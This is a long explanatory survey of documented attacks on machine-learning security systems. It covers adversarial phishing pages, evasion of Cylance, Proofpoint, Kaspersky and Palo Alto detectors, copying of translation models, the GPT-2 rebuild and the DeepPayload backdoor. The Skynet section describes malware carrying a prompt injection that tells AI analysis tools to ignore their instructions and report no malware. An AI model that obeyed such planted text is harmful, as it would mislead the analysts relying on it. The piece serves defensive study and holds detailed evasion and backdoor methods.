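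The team acknowledged part of this problem, writing that they could not be certain that the pages had little in common with computed attacks. They thought it sensible to conclude that an attacker would choose a cheap method that works over an expensive one, and they extended this argument to real attackers in general. Apruzzese and colleagues raised the question of whether real attackers compute gradients in slides for a February 2023 conference, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

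The two authors also had to infer intent from screenshots because they could not ask the phishers. A blurred logo may be a deliberate defense against text recognition, or the phisher may have copied a small image and enlarged it. A phisher may have left out a company name to use the same page against customers of many companies.

Other people can at least check the judgments, because the website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* provides screenshots of all 100 pages. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which Apruzzese also co-wrote, used some of them to test whether people notice such tricks. Most of the altered pages fooled participants about as often as unaltered phishing pages did, so the tricks seem to have lost the phishers few victims. People who said they visited a brand's site often were worse at spotting the fakes,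 which the team attributed to overconfidence. Yuan and colleagues repeated the warning about intent. They also could not test which trick had caused the company's detector to be uncertain, because they had no access to it.

Later work on other detectors suggests the same. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) identified 13 types of manipulation, all visible, in real phishing pages that detectors had missed. The subtle pixel changes that the paper also considers come from academic research. This evidence has its own bias toward visible changes, because a person looking through failures for manipulation will find the kinds that people can see.

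Phishing pages that leave out the logo still often evade detectors. *TraceScope* (2026) tested detectors that depend on logos against phishing pages with generic designs, such as a security update notice from no particular company, and they caught between about 0 and 12 percent. One page, aimed at Korean speakers, warned that the account was restricted and asked for an email address and password, but showed no name or logo. The paper's new system, also called TraceScope, caught 56 percent by also examining what a page does, including the code it loads and where that code is stored. The paper describes the missing logos as evasion. That may be right, but a page that could belong to any email provider also saves its maker from designing one for each.

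### Skynet, malware with a message for AI tools

Malware analysts increasingly use language models to help them read suspicious programs. An analysis tool extracts the code and text from a file and gives them to a model, with a request to explain what the program does or say whether it is malicious. Because the malware's developer wrote part of the model's input, they can attempt an indirect prompt injection.

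In June 2025 Check Point Research, the research group of a security company, reported a malware sample called Skynet. MITRE based its case study on that report. The sample included a passage in English that told any model reading it to forget its earlier instructions, behave like a calculator and answer that it had detected no malware. The passage did not work on the language models Check Point tested. MITRE's summary does not name the models or give the number of attempts, so the passage might still work on a weaker model or a carelessly built tool.

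Fooling a model would not necessarily have kept the file from being detected. Many security products combine several methods, and English sentences in the file do not affect a rule that looks for known malicious behavior. An analyst who runs the program will also see what it does, whatever a model has written about it. The passage may even make the file easier to catch, because a simple text search can find phrases that tell an AI to ignore its instructions, and ordinary software has no reason to contain them.

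The evidence of intent is better here than in the other cases because the text is an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, whereas a blurred logo may not have been meant for a machine. MITRE, following Check Point, still says only that the injection "appeared to be designed" to manipulate such tools. The author's wider plans are much less clear.

The program looks unfinished. It tries to detect whether it is running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that analysts use to observe malware safely, and it collects files from the computer. But it prints their contents to the screen instead of sending them to anyone, so a criminal could not use it in that form to steal data. It may have been an early version of something more serious, an experiment by a security researcher, or a joke. A user in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal, and that user could have been its author, a victim,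 or someone who had found it elsewhere.

MITRE labels the case an Incident, lists the attacker as unknown, and describes the targets as language-model tools for detecting and analyzing malware. It does not name a victim or an attacked product. Check Point found the file in the wild, which fits the Incident label, but the only attempts to fool a model that MITRE describes are tests by Check Point's researchers.

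### Damaged model files on Hugging Face

In another case that MITRE dates to 2025, somebody did get malicious files past a scanner, without addressing a language model. The files were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many models there use pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a file is opened. Researchers at ReversingLabs, a security company, found models that connected to an attacker and gave the attacker control of the user's computer.

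Hugging Face scanned uploads with Picklescan, a program that had to read a file to the end to check it. The malicious files were damaged partway through, so Picklescan could not finish reading them and did not flag them. On a user's computer, the harmful code ran before loading reached the damage and failed.

The files were damaged after the harmful code, which is a useful place for an attacker, and MITRE describes the damage as "seemingly" deliberate. The failure of the scanner, Picklescan, is documented, but MITRE's summary does not identify anyone who opened the files. Picklescan uses fixed rules to check for dangerous code, so the attacker was not misleading an AI model. Hugging Face removed the files and changed Picklescan to catch this method, though MITRE warns that it may miss other malicious pickle files.

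## Researchers who evaded malware and email filters

The phishers who blurred their logos could see nothing of the detector they were trying to evade. In five ATLAS Exercises, security researchers attacked similar automatic filters with much more information. Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, evaded the antivirus product Cylance in 2019. That same year, two consultants at Silent Break Security worked out how to get better scores from Proofpoint's email filter. In the other three exercises, Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks attacked their own detectors, Kaspersky once and Palo Alto Networks twice.

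### How a filter reaches a verdict

Malware and email filters first use a parser to extract features from a file or email. A feature can be anything measurable, such as a program's size, its compilation date, the Windows functions it calls, or the readable text inside it. Most email features are words. A model then combines the features into one score, and the filter compares that score with a threshold to reach a verdict.

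In the simplest model, each feature has a weight that the model learned from past examples, and the score is the sum

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if the file has feature i and 0 if it does not. Suppose that a higher score means a safer file, as at Cylance and Proofpoint, and that the filter blocks everything below 0. With invented weights, a password stealer might fare like this:

| Feature | Weight | Original file | File with added text |
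|---|---|---|---|
| Reads other programs' memory | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Downloads a file and runs it | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Has no publisher's signature | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Opens an ordinary window with a menu | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 20 phrases common in harmless programs | +0.5 each | 0 | +10 |
| **Score** | | **−8** | **+2** |
| **Verdict** | | Blocked | Allowed |

The attacker has added 20 phrases to the end of the file, though 16 would have been enough. Nothing executes them there, so the program still steals passwords as before. In the formulation f(x + δ), the added phrases are δ. The only limit on them is that the program must keep working. They can be obvious to a person, since nobody looks at the inside of a program.

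Adding to malware is much easier than removing code from it. For example, deleting the code that reads other programs' memory would improve the malware's score but leave it unable to steal passwords.

Commercial filters mostly use neural networks, which combine features in several layers, so the effect of one phrase depends on what else is in the file. The gradient, instead of the weights, measures each feature's effect, and it differs from file to file.

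### Cylance and the text of a video game

Cylance, which the software company BlackBerry owned by 2019, promoted its antivirus product for its machine learning. The model was stored on the customer's computer, so anyone with the product also had an encrypted copy of the model.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm's researchers evaded Cylance's antivirus software. They said they had no expertise in AI, and they mostly used ordinary reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates. They first switched on detailed logging and found that Cylance logged a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords, scored −852.

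Next they found the encrypted model inside one of the product's files. They had expected to spend days or weeks decrypting and studying it, but instead they wrote a small program that passed the encrypted model to Cylance's own scoring code. The program gave the same copy of Mimikatz a score of −0.852764, which was the score in the log on a different scale. They could now score any file as often as they liked.

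Following the scoring code step by step, they saw a file turn into a list of 7,000 feature values. Thousands of lines of code did the conversion. One part, for example, compared the file's compile date with 3,523 ranges of dates, and each range changed certain values in the list. Three matrix multiplications then reduced the list x to a score:

h₁ = σ(Ax), h₂ = σ(Bh₁), s = σ(Ch₂)

A, B and C are the matrices that make up the trained model, h₁ and h₂ are lists of 256 intermediate values, and σ is a function that squeezes its input into a fixed range.

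Cylance's product then applied a second mechanism, which the company called centroids. It compared the file with a few dozen known families of programs, and if the file was close enough to one of them, the centroid verdict replaced that of the main model. Skylight suspected that Cylance had added the mechanism in a hurry to correct mistakes. The researchers considered disguising malware as one of the approved programs but decided against it because the comparison used thousands of features, some extremely hard to change.

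But the list of approved programs included a popular online game, which they later identified as Rocket League. They reasoned that if Cylance had once needed an exception for the game, it might have retrained the main model afterwards to classify the game correctly, and the retraining might have biased the model toward approving anything that resembled it. They already knew that many of the 7,000 features depended on the text strings in a file, which are easy to add. So they bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text from it and added the text to the end of Mimikatz. The score went from −852 to +999. Later they removed every string that the model did not look up, which left 60 kilobytes.

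Skylight reported that the method worked on all ten malware types on the Center for Internet Security's list of the most common in May 2019. In a larger collection of 384 malicious files, some stayed below the threshold until the researchers attached the text several times. In the end, 340 files (88.54 percent) passed as harmless, with an average score of 750. The researchers also ran modified malware on virtual machines protected by Cylance, which did not stop it.

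That last test matters more than the percentages, because it involved the installed product and not only its scoring code.

MITRE's account of the case differs from Skylight's on how the bypass worked. According to MITRE, the researchers bypassed the model because the second mechanism overrode the first. According to Skylight, the second mechanism only suggested which game to buy, and the added text fooled the main model. A defender who relied on the ATLAS version might remove the override and consider the problem solved. MITRE also dates the case to 7 September 2019, when Skylight presented the work at a conference in Sydney, although the firm had published it on 18 July.

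### BlackBerry's reply and the fix

Loeb (2019) noted in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing. The company therefore had to respond publicly within days. BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the flaw but denied that it was a universal bypass, saying it got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. It pointed to the product's other defenses, such as those against malicious scripts and memory tampering.

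The objection has some force, since 44 of Skylight's 384 files were still caught. But BlackBerry did not explain why the other components did not stop Skylight's modified malware. They may have been switched off in the test or not built to catch those programs.

*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, an American group that coordinates the handling of software flaws, gives a reported success rate of about 85 percent for the bypass and a rate of 50 percent from Cylance's internal tests. It does not describe the files used in Cylance's tests. CERT pointed out that the difference matters little to an attacker, because at either rate it takes little effort to find a version that evades detection. Someone who owns a copy of the product can test each file first and send out only those that work. CERT added that unsophisticated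 attackers could use the method, since it did not require rewriting the malware.

BlackBerry added checks to the parser to catch manipulated features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. In the invented example, the second change would make the filter treat a file as suspicious if its score came almost entirely from the 20 phrases, and the third would delete the phrases from the table.

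Accounts differ on when customers were safe. In its statement for the CERT advisory, Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw and deployed the patch automatically, and CERT dated the patch to 21 July. But on 7 September Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus. The researchers could not check Cylance's claim that it had fixed the business edition, CylancePROTECT.

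The evidence for that claim comes from SE Labs, a testing organization that BlackBerry asked to examine the new version. SE Labs altered common malware from several families, using Skylight's technique and some others, and found that the machine learning features caught every variation. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), which announced the result, doesn't give the number of files or name the other techniques. The test covered CylancePROTECT, so it doesn't contradict Skylight's finding about the home edition.

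Blocking known tricks also doesn't show that a model is secure, because the next attacker will study the new model and look for new ones. CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's strings and make similar attacks harder to find. But it judged from experience with other neural networks that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". CERT had not tested the patched product, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes them harder to tamper with than images.

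In a press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, called the bypass "a world-first, proven global attack" on a security company's machine learning, qualifying the claim with "as far as I know". Skylight was confident that the same process would work against other products that relied on AI alone, but it reported tests only on Cylance.

### Proofpoint and the scores in the headers

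Nick Landers and Will Pearce of Silent Break Security attacked Proofpoint's Email Protection without a copy of the filter. It ran between the internet and a company's mail server, where outsiders couldn't access it. But it wrote its scores into each email's headers, technical lines that most mail programs hide, so that customers could see how it had rated the message.

An outsider could obtain these headers through bounced mail. For example, a sender might write to an address that does not exist at a company using Proofpoint. The filter scores the message, adds the header and passes the message on. The company's mail server finds no such mailbox and returns a failure notice containing the header. The sender can then see how Proofpoint scored that text and repeat the process with another. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists such bounces among the conditions the attack needs.

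The number in that title comes from CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Machine learning weaknesses seldom fit the catalog well because it was made for faults in code that a programmer can correct. But this product disclosed its scores, which was a concrete flaw to list.

Landers and Pearce used the scores to train a proxy model. For evasion, the procedure has four stages:

1. The attacker collects inputs together with the target's answers to them.
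2. The attacker trains a model of their own to give the same answers.
3. They search the proxy for inputs that it misjudges. They can see its gradient and make millions of attempts without anyone noticing.
4. They send the best results to the target.

The last stage works only if an input that fools the proxy also fools the target, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is common because two models that learned from similar data tend to rely on the same superficial regularities. If harmless emails in both training sets happen to contain a certain word, both models will probably learn to associate that word with harmless email.

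According to MITRE, the headers contained several scores. Landers and Pearce chose one called "mlxlogscore" because it correlated with the others. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer mail. They trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring word order, and used the network to find which words affected the score most. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised it, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. "Unsub" is probably the beginning of "unsubscribe", which is common in bulk mail.

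With this knowledge, the two wrote malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter. They presented the work at DerbyCon, a hacker conference, on 7 September 2019. Their talk, *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), was about what red teams could do with machine learning. The code and the collected scores are public. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) describe them as a way to steal scored datasets and make "a copy-cat model for abuse".

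MITRE writes that the emails bypassed the protection system, but gives no success rate, number of emails sent or comparison of scores before and after. In *CVE-2019-20634*, its catalog entry for the same flaw, MITRE more cautiously writes that an attacker can craft emails that receive preferable scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". Only the better scores are documented, not delivery to an inbox.

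Proofpoint replied that mlxlogscore was an interim value inside its older spam engine and that the product did not use it directly to block anything. The engine handled only spam, not viruses. The company said most customers ran it together with a newer engine that updated its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient, so a copy trained on one batch of scores would not match it. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes.

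These are plausible reasons to expect a copy to go out of date, but they rely on Proofpoint's own statements. Proofpoint also acknowledged that all versions of Email Protection were affected and that only the "vast majority" of customers had the newer engine, which left some customers exposed.

The company rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Its rating allowed for a small loss of confidential information and no loss of integrity, so Proofpoint treated the problem as a leak of scores, not a failure to filter. It recommended that customers have the filter check that a recipient exists before passing a message on, which prevents the bounces. Customers could also stop adding the header without affecting the filtering. Either measure makes it harder to build a copy but doesn't fix the weaknesses that the copy revealed.

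### Kaspersky's attack on a detector like its own

In 2021 a team at the antivirus company Kaspersky studied what an attacker could do with less access than Skylight had. The team distinguished three kinds of attack and tested the first two. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, as Skylight did after taking Cylance's from the installed product. In a gray-box attack, the product computes the features on the user's computer and sends them to a model on the company's servers, so the attacker can study the features and get a verdict on any file but can't see the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the features either.

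MITRE writes that the team attacked one of Kaspersky's antimalware models. Kaspersky's article sometimes refers to "our product model", but it describes the network in the experiments as one the team built to resemble that model. This network was trained on about 300 million files, half of them malware. Its features were the data in a program's header, the number and size of its sections (the blocks that make up a Windows program), statistics on the bytes in each section, and the text strings.

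The team set the threshold so that one clean file in 100,000 would cause a false alarm. At that setting, the network caught about 60 percent of the malware in the test collection. Antivirus companies accept this miss rate because customers abandon products that delete harmless files, and because other components can catch some of the malware the network misses.

To evade the network, the team calculated how the score responded to each feature and changed the features step by step:

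x ← R(x + εg)

Here x is the list of features, g is the direction in which the score moves toward "harmless", and ε is the size of the step. R changes the features back to values a real file could have. For example, file sizes had to stay within limits, and byte counts had to add up to the size of the section. The team added only new sections and strings, leaving the original program untouched so that it would normally still run.

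With full access, this allowed about 89 percent of the malicious files the network had previously caught to evade detection. Out of 1,000 malware files, the network would have caught about 600 before the changes and about 66 after.

Changing only the strings removed 80 percent of detections, and changing only the section statistics removed 73 percent, with seven added sections. Many of the strings that helped most were ordinary names from programs with menus and message boxes. In the reverse experiment, which made harmless files look malicious, the most helpful strings included the names of functions for downloading a file and for reading another program's memory.

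The team also looked for a universal addition, one block that would work on any file, as Skylight's text nearly had. It averaged the sections from its successful attacks into one, which removed only 17 percent of detections. Grouping the sections and averaging each group raised that to between 25 and 30 percent. Kaspersky concluded that its network had no universal section. But this experiment covered section statistics, whereas Skylight had used strings, and in Kaspersky's data the attack repeatedly selected some of the same string features for many different files. A universal list of strings might have worked better.

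For the gray-box test, the team trained several proxy models with different structures on files that the original network had never seen. It labeled the files in two ways, using verdicts from the original network alone and from the complete antivirus product. It then attacked the proxies and tested the resulting files on the original network. This removed about as many detections as the white-box attack, and sometimes more, but took more steps. Keeping the model on a server therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could study the features and request verdicts.

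Kaspersky stored the strings in a Bloom filter, a fixed row of bits in which each string switches on a few. The experiment made the attacker's task easier by switching on individual bits. A real attacker would have to find a string for each bit and accept the other bits that string switched on. The team reported that this difference had almost no effect. The percentages describe the network's classifications, and Kaspersky did not report how many altered programs still ran.

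### Four attempts at a defense

Kaspersky tried or discussed several ways to harden the network. The network was still easy to fool after distillation, which trains a second model on the scores of the first. Adding random sections and string bits to the training files did not help either.

A third method, which partly worked, was to score each file several times while randomly switching off parts of the network. The team found that scores varied more for altered malware than for ordinary malware. A limit on this variation would catch half of the altered files and also flag about 10 percent of the unaltered ones, which would do no harm because those files are malware too. The company does not report what share of clean files would be flagged, which would determine whether a product could use the method.

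The fourth idea relies on adding content to a file being easier than removing it. In a monotonic network, no feature can make a file look safer, so an attacker gains nothing from pasting in text. In the invented example, if the filter ignores all positive weights, the password stealer scores −9 with or without the 20 phrases. But a legitimate update program that downloads files and lacks a signature would score −5, whereas in the original filter the phrases and window it naturally contains would have raised its score to +6. A threshold of −6 still separates the two programs, but the gap has shrunk from 14 points to 4, and with thousands of real programs some would be misclassified. Kaspersky explained why such a network would resist the attack but reported no test of its accuracy.

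The company responded to its own findings much as BlackBerry had, saying that its products also use behavior in a test environment, statistics from other users, fixed rules and human analysts, so fooling one model does not by itself get malware through. This is reasonable, but the 2021 experiments did not test it because they measured only the network.

### Two detectors at Palo Alto Networks

Malware that has infected a computer usually contacts a server for instructions, a process called command and control. A network filter can look for these messages in web traffic, even when the malware itself has gone undetected. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a network security company, tested two such filters. MITRE dates both tests to 2020 but gives no month or day.

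In the first case, the team wanted to evade a model that examines web request headers, the lines that describe a browser or program and its request. MITRE reports that the researchers chose a published method for recognizing malicious web addresses as representative and trained a proxy model on about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious headers. The proxy caught about 99 percent of the malicious headers, with a false alarm rate of about 0.01 percent. It was more than 99 percent confident that a sample from known malware was malicious.

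The researchers then removed header fields that command and control traffic typically doesn't use, such as the one that controls caching. They could do this because the malware didn't need those fields. They queried the model and adjusted the requests until it classified them as harmless with more than 80 percent confidence. MITRE doesn't say how many requests they crafted, so it is unclear whether the method worked on most malware traffic or on a few examples.

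The second exercise concerned domain names. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. If they all contacted the same address, defenders would block it, so many botnets use a domain generation algorithm, which gives the infected machines and the operator the same long series of new, often random-looking names. The operator registers one of them, and the machines try the names until they reach it. Detectors look for names whose letter sequences suggest that an algorithm generated them.

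The team tested a publicly available neural network for this task on about 50 million names from 64 botnet families. Before any attempt at evasion, it recognized more than 70 percent of the names in only 16 of the families. The researchers then inserted one string, once, into the names from those 16 families, and detection fell below 25 percent for each family. A botnet operator could easily adopt this change, because the operator and the botnet's machines would only have to make the same insertion.

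MITRE also writes that the technique evades most machine learning detectors for such names. The figures it gives come from one public model.

### Which attacks reached a live product?

MITRE lists a product or model of the vendor as the target in all five cases. What the researchers tested was often something else.

| Case | What the researchers could see | Where they prepared the attack | Where they tested it | Reported result |
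|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance, 2019 | The whole model, from the installed product | On the model itself | Live product | 340 of 384 malicious files passed |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | Scores for their own emails | Proxy trained on those scores | Live product, according to MITRE | Better scores, no success rate |
| Kaspersky, 2021 | Everything in one test, features and verdicts in another | The network itself, then proxies | A network similar to the product's | About 89% of detections removed with full access, similar through proxies |
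| Palo Alto Networks, web traffic, 2020 | Enough to match the production model's data and performance | Proxy | Proxy; live detector unclear | Crafted requests rated harmless with over 80% confidence |
| Palo Alto Networks, domain names, 2020 | A public model | Public model | Public model; live detector unclear | Detection below 25% for all 16 families |

MITRE's wording leaves it unclear whether the Palo Alto Networks team's two attacks worked on real products. In the traffic case, MITRE's summary describes a model that the team built, queried and evaded, but the last step refers to "online evasion", the phrase MITRE uses elsewhere for attacks on the real system. In the domain name case, MITRE writes that the altered names evaded "the target" detector but gives figures only for the public detector. Both entries cite work on detection methods, not a report of the exercises. The safest reading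 is that both attacks worked on stand-ins and may also have worked on the products.

As employees, Palo Alto's researchers also had the advantage of knowing that their proxy model had been trained on data similar to the production model's and performed about as well. An outsider could build the same proxy from public research but would not know how closely it resembled the product until they attacked the product.

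Skylight had the original model, so it didn't need a proxy. Landers and Pearce had the least access, but each message they sent came back with a precise score, which is much more useful for training a copy than "blocked" or "delivered". Both products disclosed their scores for the convenience of legitimate users, Cylance in a log and Proofpoint in an email header, and MITRE classifies both disclosures under the same technique. A vendor can quickly stop disclosing scores, but Kaspersky's result suggests that this gives limited protection, because Kaspersky trained its proxies on verdicts alone.

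### How robust are such filters now?

The success rates above are for models that have since changed. BlackBerry was on its sixth generation of models in 2019 and said they needed periodic retraining, and Proofpoint was moving customers to an engine that it said kept changing. The text from Rocket League may no longer work, and the 89 percent success rate may no longer hold for Kaspersky's current product.

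Alexey Antonov, the data scientist who led Kaspersky's team, says in a later Kaspersky article that adversarial examples are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. One reason is the computation required. Raff and colleagues report that training a robust model, which such inputs cannot easily fool, can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training a normal one. They also report that the robust model is usually less accurate on everyday inputs.

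They give a formula for when the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every attack fools the normal model, and a missed attack is as bad as any other mistake, the two models do equally well when z = Ap. For a model that is 95 percent accurate and faces 1 percent attacks, the robust version must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth having. Because this margin is so small, they advise most companies not to bother with robust models.

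Security filters are a harder case because one missed piece of ransomware can cost far more than a false alarm. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same equation puts the break-even point at about 86 percent. Even so, a malware filter that lost nine points of accuracy would be hard to sell, which helps explain why BlackBerry, Kaspersky and Proofpoint all responded by pointing to their other layers of defense. Skylight and CERT, which did not sell those layers, also recommended combining machine learning with traditional methods.

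Several layers of defense are harder to fool than one, but they also give an attacker more places to look for weaknesses. Chand, Nikiforakis and Vadrevu (2025) got past the anti-phishing systems of major email providers without attacking the scoring model. They used the tracking methods that marketers put into emails to learn when someone opens a message. A provider's automatic scanner also triggers these trackers when it loads a message in advance or examines one that a user has reported. The researchers found that the scanners' requests differed recognizably from those of ordinary readers, and used the differences to identify and evade the scanners. A phisher who can tell a scanner from a person can show the scanner a harmless page. Even a perfectly robust model would then miss the attack, because it would be classifying the harmless page.

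This is a newer form of the Proofpoint problem, since the filter again exposes information about itself to the sender. In the TraceScope tests of 2026, detectors that rely on logos missed most pages without a brand, so those tests also give no evidence that filters have become hard to evade.

Proofpoint now describes its detection models as several complementary layers, trained on its own threat data, labeled messages, web content and sender reputation. It keeps the training method secret. Before deploying a model, it uses labeled datasets to measure precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malicious items caught). These measures cover only mail that has already been collected and sorted. Landers and Pearce wrote their emails after studying the filter's scores, and a test for that kind of attack would need people who keep rewriting their emails until the filter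 lets them through.

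## Researchers who copied, poisoned or backdoored models

The consultants who attacked Proofpoint trained a rough copy of its filter to help them evade it. In seven other ATLAS Exercises, researchers copied whole models, altered finished ones, or studied how altered models, data and software could reach other people. One team made live translation services mistranslate text. Most of the others stopped before anything harmful could reach a user.

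### Copying three translation services

Anyone can send text to an online translator and use the translations to train a rival system. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) describes how three Berkeley researchers copied Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing Translator and Systran this way. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the services and trained a separate network on each service's German translations. They did not know the structure of the services' models or what data the companies had used.

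The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. The copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on news articles and within 0.9 points on transcripts of talks. The team also copied Google's translation from Nepali, which has few translated texts to learn from, starting with only untranslated Nepali sentences. That copy scored 22.0, against 22.1 for Google and 15.1 for the best public system.

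Two translation models can have the same score but make different mistakes, and an attacker can find Google's mistakes by studying a copy only if the copy makes the same ones. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared each copy's translations directly with the original's, which gave BLEU scores between 65.6 and 69.0. In a separate experiment, two models they trained on identical data from different random starting points scored only 62.1 against each other.

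The team then used the copies to search for inputs that caused errors. They could compute gradients because they owned the copies. A translation model represents each piece of a word as a list of numbers, e. For each position in a sentence, the gradient g measures how changes in those numbers affect the distance from the wrong translation the attacker wants. The attack tries the 50 pieces in the vocabulary with the lowest e · g, keeps the one that works best, and repeats.

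The team tried to flip a chosen German word to its opposite by changing a few English words. In a second attack, they replaced the words of a hostile sentence with gibberish while keeping the copy's translation the same, so that nonsense input would produce a threat. They tried both attacks on 200 sentences.

| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service (BLEU, news) | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
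| Quality of the copy (BLEU, news) | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Word flips that worked on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Share of those that also worked on the service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Nonsense that worked on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Share of those that also worked on the service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

For Google, 175 of the 200 word flips worked on the copy, and about 38 of those also worked on the real service. The copy accounts for only part of this success. When the team searched for errors on a model trained on ordinary public translations instead, 8.8 percent carried over to Google, about half the rate for the copy.

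Some errors could do harm. When the team changed 100°F to 102°F in a plea for help, Google's German translation gave the temperature as a comfortable 22°C. The team also found a phrase that made Bing drop everything written after it in 76 of 100 tests. MITRE attributes the dropped sentences to Google and Systran but not to Bing, the system on which the team measured the effect.

Wallace and colleagues carried out these attacks on the public services in April 2020. They deleted their copies and data and reported the weaknesses to the three companies. The further threat is hypothetical, such as a thief launching a competing service or using the errors to embarrass a provider. As evidence that companies do copy each other, the researchers cited Google's 2011 accusation, which Microsoft denied, that Bing had copied its search results through browser toolbars.

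The queries would have cost about 12,800 dollars through Google's paid interface and 6,000 through Bing's. The team estimated that scraping a free website would cost about 10 dollars in rented computer time, since many public translation pages did not limit the number of requests. These figures exclude the cost of training, for which a Google research program supplied the computers.

As a defense, the team proposed answering some requests with a slightly different translation, chosen to push a copier's training in the wrong direction. In a laboratory test, this lowered the copy's score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the original's from 34.6 to 33.8. Few companies would make their own product worse for a slightly larger drop in the quality of rivals' copies, and the method also has to generate 100 candidate translations for each request. The paper does not report whether any of the three companies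 adopted it.

### Was the rebuilding of GPT-2 an attack?

In 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. The company held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), because it was concerned that people would use it for spam, fake news and impersonation. Before OpenAI released that version, researchers at Brown University built and published their own. MITRE dates the case to 22 August 2019.

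In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say that two master's students with no experience in language modeling replicated GPT-2. The students adapted the public code of a similar model, Grover. Like OpenAI, they trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The two collections differ because OpenAI had published few details of how it cleaned its data and the students could not reach its researchers. Their model still predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most test datasets. Google's research program again supplied the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices.

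The Berkeley team trained its copies on the services' outputs. The Brown students could not do this because OpenAI had not made the large model available. They worked from a published description, an encoder OpenAI had released with its smaller models, and public web pages. They entered no system and took nothing OpenAI had kept secret, and scientists routinely repeat published work in this way.

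The case arguably belongs here because OpenAI had treated secrecy as a safety measure and the students defeated it, which they said was their aim. They wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate, and that many others could do what they had done. MITRE likewise concludes that a "bad actor" with enough skill and computing power could have rebuilt GPT-2 and misused it.

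The case is better read as a test of a release policy than as an attack in the usual sense. Publishing the finished model could still have affected other people, because a spammer would no longer have needed 50,000 dollars to obtain one. The students defended the release by arguing that large language models were also the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

OpenAI later released the full model, and the students' dataset has stayed in use longer than their copy. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month. Rebuilding has also become much cheaper. Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*, noted that a public program could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for 20 dollars. That version has 124 million parameters, about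 a twelfth as many as the one the students rebuilt.

### DeepPayload: a backdoor in a finished model

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The usual way to create one is to poison the training data, for example by adding pictures that carry a small mark and a false label. Poisoning doesn't work against an app already on people's phones, because its model is no longer being trained.

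Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) found in *DeepPayload* that an attacker could leave a trained model unchanged and attach a tiny second network beside it. The attack uses a trigger detector, which looks for a chosen object in the camera image, and a switch, which sends the app either the model's real answer or one the attacker chose in advance.

The team trained the detector with only 5 to 10 photographs of the trigger, which they resized, skewed, brightened or darkened and blended into more than 13,000 ordinary pictures. They also blended unrelated images into the same pictures so that the detector would learn to recognize the trigger rather than the blending. For each visual pattern, the detector keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the picture, so it can detect a small object in a corner. It has about 30,000 parameters, compared with 3.5 million in the smallest model the team attached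 it to.

The switch was less straightforward, because a neural network has no "if" statement. It only does arithmetic on whatever comes in. The team therefore wrote the choice as arithmetic:

output = m · t + (1 − m) · f(x)

Here f(x) is the original model's answer to the image x, t is the attacker's answer, and m is 1 if the detector's score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Without the trigger, the first term is zero and the app gives the original model's answer. With the trigger, the second term is zero and the app gives the attacker's answer.

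The team asked 30 people to photograph three triggers in their own surroundings. The detector found 89.3 percent of the alert icons on phone screens, 73.2 percent of the face masks and 58.1 percent of the handwritten letters. An attacker could move the object and try again, so these rates would often be good enough. The 93.5 percent success rate in the paper's summary is the detector's overall accuracy for the icon, the easiest trigger, and includes photographs without a trigger. Adding the detector lowered the original models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points and added less than 2 milliseconds of processing time per image.

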